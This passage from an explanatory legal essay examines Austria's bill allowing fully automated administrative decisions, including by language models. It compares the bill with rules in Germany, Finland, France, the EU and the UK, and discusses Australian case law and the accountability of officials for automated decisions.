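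The state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, told a parliamentary committee that only mass decisions, such as those on similar grant applications, would qualify. According to APA-OTS's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2026), he expressly excluded individual building permits, and a ministry representative said that AI would not weigh evidence.

The bill itself contains neither of these limits. It requires only that a type of case be suitable for automation, given its facts, its legal questions and the state of technology. epicenter.works (2026) was therefore right to object that no provision restricts automation to simple mass procedures. According to the notes, the simpler a type of case is, the more readily it will qualify, so a court could strike down a regulation that automated complicated building permits if someone challenged it.

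In its comments on an earlier draft, the Austrian Bar (ÖRAK) wanted a mandatory consultation on every such regulation to examine whether the procedure was suitable. This safeguard would take little effort, and it would work best if the authority also had to publish its test results, so that outsiders could argue about error rates instead of guessing at them.

### How long people have to object

A person who receives an automated decision has two weeks to object, and being unhappy with the result is reason enough. The objection cancels the decision, whether or not it was lawful, and a human official must then make a new one. epicenter.works calls two weeks a tight window because errors by a language model can be hard to spot. The short deadline is less serious than it sounds, since a person doesn't need to find an error to object.

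The deadline is a bigger problem for people who have no reason to suspect an error. Suppose an automated decision grants a family €600 when the law entitles them to €900. The letter looks like good news, so they may not object. If they notice the error, objecting cancels the whole decision, including the €600, until an official decides again. Brazil's audit court handled this better by ordering the social security institute to pay the undisputed amount in the meantime.

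The authority has two months to revoke or change an automated decision on its own initiative, although it must protect the person's acquired rights as far as possible. Süleyman Zorba, a Green member of parliament, said that this undermined legal certainty, according to APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026). A business that spends its grant in the first week would have good reason to worry about having to repay it. But the power also lets the authority correct errors found in spot checks, which would otherwise be of little use. Parliament could have kept most of this benefit by letting authorities make corrections in the person's favour at any time, which the code already allows, and requiring proof of a specific error before they take anything away.

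The bill also creates a general basis for what the government calls "no-stop" procedures, in which an authority grants a benefit without an application because it already has the data it needs. Austria already pays some family allowances this way. This is probably the most attractive part of the bill for people who don't know what they are entitled to, and even some of the bill's critics liked it.

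### The argument about language models

The government's main reasons for the bill are better service, less bureaucracy and cheaper procedures. Pröll said that technology would support the administration and not replace it, which is hard to reconcile with a provision meant to remove the official's approval. Wolfgang Gerstl of the governing People's Party said that no decision would simply be left to an AI. Whether that holds depends on how authorities use the power, since the bill doesn't exclude any type of software.

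epicenter.works objects most strongly to large language models. It argues that they invent facts, that nobody can fully explain how they reach an answer, and that they absorb biases in training which no choice of supplier can remove. It cites error rates of roughly 17% to 33% for specialised legal AI. That range matches a Stanford test of legal research tools from 2024, so it is weak evidence about what newer models would do with a standard form. But even a much lower rate would be a problem if the software wrote convincing reasons for its mistakes.

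In its open letter to parliament, the organisation accepts fully automated decisions in clearly defined, low-risk, rule-based mass procedures. Veit Dengler, an independent member of parliament, thought the administration had to automate more, but wanted the law to treat generative AI separately from other automation. According to APA-OTS, he considered the risk to the rule of law and to people's data too high without that separation.

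The bill addresses these worries mainly through the requirement of decisive influence, which comes from Austria's Constitutional Court. In 1987, when computers were already printing official decisions, the court held that the authority named on a decision must really have caused it and must be able to control the process. According to the bill's explanatory notes, an official can meet this requirement for software with written rules by approving the program in advance, because every result then follows from what the official approved. With machine learning, according to the notes, nobody may be able to predict or retrace a particular result. The authority must therefore be able to trace the training data and test the system, and must have enough information to make a well-founded forecast of its results.

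It isn't clear that forecasting a model's error rate counts as controlling its decisions. Suppose a model agrees with experienced officials in 990 of 1,000 test cases. The authority can forecast that about 1% of its decisions will be wrong, but it can't predict which ones or what will cause the errors. epicenter.works argues that the four safeguards are ordinary IT management and avoid the question of decisive influence. A court will probably have to decide whether an authority must control each result or only the general quality of the results.

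Klagsverband, an association that supports victims of discrimination, raised a related problem with the earlier draft, which didn't say whether authorities could use systems that the EU's AI Act classifies as high-risk (Klagsverband, 2026). The notes say only that the Act applies directly.

### Germany, Finland and France

Three other European countries set different limits on automated decisions. To compare their rules, it helps to consider how each would apply to a learned model whose weights are fixed before use, such as the one that accepts injury claims in New Zealand.

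Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act sets two conditions for fully automating a decision. A law or regulation must permit it, and the authority must have neither discretion over the outcome nor a "margin of assessment", which is room to judge whether a legal condition is met without full court review. German courts treat most vague legal terms as having one correct meaning, which they can review in full, so the second condition does not exclude a decision merely because a term calls for judgement. Tax assessments have a separate rule.

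Section 35a doesn't specify how the software must work, so a fixed model could help to establish a fact, for example by reading a scanned certificate, if the law then determines the result. A model that predicts what officials would have decided would be much harder to justify, because the authority has to apply the statute, and resemblance to past cases is not one of the statute's conditions.

Austria's government takes a looser view of discretion. According to the notes, an authority may automate a discretionary decision if it can settle in advance how to use its discretion. Fixing the approach in advance means similar cases are treated alike, but it can't provide for unforeseen circumstances, which was the problem with Australia's automatic cancellations.

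Finland added rules on automation to its Administrative Procedure Act in 2023. An authority may automate a case if nothing in it needs individual consideration, or if a person has already considered the parts that do. The decision must follow processing rules that people drew up in advance. This probably excludes a learned model, even one that never changes, because no person wrote its weights. An agency might try to get around this with a written rule that accepts every claim the model scores above 99%, much as New Zealand's rules engine does. That rule would satisfy the law's wording but defeat its purpose, because the reasons for each result would still be in the model.

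In June 2018, France's Constitutional Council upheld a law that allowed authorities to base individual decisions solely on algorithms, but it ruled out algorithms that can revise their own rules without the responsible agency's control and validation. The agency must also be able to explain to the person affected, clearly and in detail, how the algorithm was applied to them. It can't base a decision solely on an algorithm if disclosing how the algorithm works would reveal a protected secret.

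Fixing a model's weights therefore removes one French objection, but the agency still has a duty to explain. It could meet that duty for a model that only adds up a few weighted answers, but it would struggle to do so for a large neural network, even one that never changed. An agency may also retrain a model, as long as it checks and approves the new version.

The table applies the four rules to different kinds of software. Its entries are interpretations of the legal texts, and courts could disagree with several of them.

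| | Written rules | Fixed model that people can follow | Fixed model that people can't follow | Model that revises itself in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Yes, in suitable cases | Probably, after testing | Possibly, if officials can forecast its results | Generally no |
| Germany | Yes, if the law permits it and leaves no discretion | Mainly to establish facts | Mainly to establish facts, and harder to defend | Not expressly barred |
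| Finland | Yes, if nothing needs individual consideration | Probably not | No | No |
| France | Yes, with an explanation on request | Yes, with an explanation on request | Only if the agency can explain the result | No, unless the agency validates each change |

Finland's rule is the easiest to check, since an inspector can ask to see the rules and find out who wrote them. France's is closer to what a refused applicant needs, but how well it works depends on how demanding courts are about explanations. Canada ties the amount of human involvement to a system's likely impact.

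### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also applies in all four countries. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Governments mostly rely on the last exception. Austria's right to object is meant to be such a safeguard, although the bill's preface, Österreichisches Parlament's *Vorblatt und WFA*, says that the new rules fall outside the scope of EU law.

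In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an agency to argue that a decision isn't "solely" automated because somebody signs each result. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that rates people's creditworthiness. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA. When she asked how the company had calculated it, she received only general information. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision.

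The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise there would have been a gap in protection, because the bank couldn't explain the score and the company that could would have had no duty under Article 22.

Two weeks later, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the same reasoning to a government tool that estimated job seekers' chances of finding work. It sent the case back to a lower court to establish how far the estimates determined what counsellors did. Decision support can therefore count as a fully automated decision under European law even when an official formally makes the choice.

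The court didn't specify how strong the influence has to be. A high rate of agreement between officials and the score isn't enough to show strong influence. A better measure is how often officials would have reached the same result without seeing the score. The judge in Dane County agreed with the algorithm only slightly more often after seeing its advice, so the judge can't have drawn on it very strongly. Few agencies measure this, so a court will usually have to rely on instructions, workloads and testimony.

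### Britain's change of 2025

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act generally permits significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with safeguards, where Article 22 had prohibited them with exceptions. An organisation must tell people about such decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

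The Act also defines a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This should stop an agency from escaping the safeguards by having an official sign off as a formality, much as the SCHUFA ruling does. But ministers can define by regulation what counts as meaningful, so a future government could weaken the test without a new Act.

The change probably matters more to companies than to government departments, which could already automate decisions that the law authorised. The main difference for a benefit claimant is that she now has to ask for a person to intervene after the software has decided, whereas under a prohibition the department has to justify automation before it starts. People who are ill or can't read the decision letter are less likely to ask.

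### Whether a computer's letter is a decision

These laws assume that a computer's output can be a decision. In 2018, Australia's Full Federal Court cast doubt on this in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*. Mr Pintarich owed tax and a large amount of interest. An officer entered some details into a template, and the computer produced a letter saying that he could settle by paying about A$839,000, including interest, by a certain date. He paid on time, but the tax office later demanded more interest.

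He argued that the letter recorded a decision to let him off the rest. Two of the three judges disagreed. In their view, a decision requires a person to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it outwardly. The officer had not considered whether to cancel the interest, so the letter recorded no decision to do so. The third judge, Duncan Kerr, dissented. He thought the law could not keep requiring a human mental process when computers were increasingly making decisions.

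The ruling is really about a misleading letter, although it is often cited as if it were about automated decisions in general. An officer had started the process, and the software did not determine what happened to the interest. Still, the majority's reasoning creates a problem for full automation. If nobody has reached a conclusion, a refusal from a computer might not be a decision either, and the applicant might have nothing to appeal against. An agency could also disown a generous letter that somebody had relied on, as happened to Pintarich.

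Austria's Constitutional Court had taken the opposite view in 1987. It held that the constitution doesn't require a decision to be traceable to a particular person's thinking, as long as people can tell which authority is responsible and that authority really controls the process. This seems the better approach, because a claimant can find out which office sent a letter but can't prove what an official was thinking.

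### Statutes that make it the official's decision

Parliaments can avoid the problem by specifying in law whose decision it is. Section 6A of Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 lets the secretary of the department arrange for computer programs to make decisions under the secretary's control, and treats each decision as the secretary's own. Section 495A of the Migration Act 1958 does the same for the immigration minister. In Britain, section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation.

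Such a statute prevents the Pintarich problem in the area it covers. It also deals with Miller's point that nobody can hand a statutory power to a machine, because the official legally keeps the power. But it doesn't make the decision correct. Section 6A was already in force during Robodebt, and debts calculated by averaging were still unlawful.

The condition "under the secretary's control" could turn out to be important. If it means only that the secretary can switch the program off, nearly any system would meet it. If the secretary must also understand what the program does, and a department bought a model it couldn't explain, the model's decisions might not legally be the secretary's. Austria's requirement of decisive influence raises the same question.

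### Whether automation leaves nobody accountable

Zorba complained that the Austrian bill leaves open who is responsible when something goes wrong. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued more generally that when a machine learns from experience, its maker and operator may be unable to predict or control what it does. He thought it would then be unfair to hold them responsible, which leaves a gap if nobody else can be responsible either.

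The documented failures don't fit this description very well. In Michigan, people chose to treat silence as fraud, and in Australia, people chose to average incomes after lawyers had warned them. Both results were predictable. Even Togo's learned model was predictable to this extent, because its designers had estimated how many of the poorest people it would miss. They couldn't have said which people, but they could answer for using a method with that error rate. Often, though, nobody can answer for a particular case.

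Accountability also covers several different things, and a statute that attributes the decision to an official restores some of them better than others.

A statute that attributes automated decisions to an authority is most useful for legal liability. A person who wants a court to overturn a decision needs to know that a decision exists and which authority made it, and the statute establishes both. Courts can sometimes attribute a decision without a statute, as the American judge did when she rejected the government's attempt to blame ChatGPT. But attribution would not have given Michigan's claimants the right to seek damages, which they fought for years to establish.

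Attributing a decision to an official helps less when a claimant wants reasons. The claimant knows who has to explain the decision, but that official can only pass on what the system recorded, which may be only a score if the model is complex. The official could write a plausible explanation afterwards, which might be worse than none because it would lead the claimant to dispute the wrong point. The Austrian notes describe a plain-language summary to accompany each automated decision, but the bill as introduced does not require one.

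Attribution also doesn't give anyone a chance to be heard. A hearing is useful only if the decision-maker can consider facts that the form didn't ask about. German law requires authorities that automate decisions to consider relevant information from the person that the automatic process would miss. Austria mostly provides the hearing afterwards, through the right to object. That is reasonable for a parking fine, but much less so when someone has to go without the income she lives on until an official looks at her case.

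Personal answerability is the hardest to restore. Section 6A attributes every automated benefit decision to a departmental secretary who has seen none of them. It is fair to ask the secretary why the department used the program, but not why the program turned down a particular claimant. Even answers to the first question can take years. In 2024, about five years after Robodebt ended, Australia's public service commissioner found that 12 current and former officials had breached their code of conduct 97 times over the scheme. Some had already left the public service, which limited the penalties they could face.

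Human decision-makers aren't very accountable either. A clerk who wrongly refuses a benefit rarely suffers for it, and claimants often never learn the clerk's name. But claimants can telephone a clerk, who may remember the case and can sometimes correct the mistake the same afternoon. An attribution statute can't replace that. An agency could come closer by naming an official for each automated system who can suspend it and must reply to complaints about its results.

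Austria is moving slightly in the other direction. The same bill removes the requirement to name the approving official on decisions that carry an authority's electronic signature, including decisions that people make. According to the notes, the name serves no particular procedural purpose.
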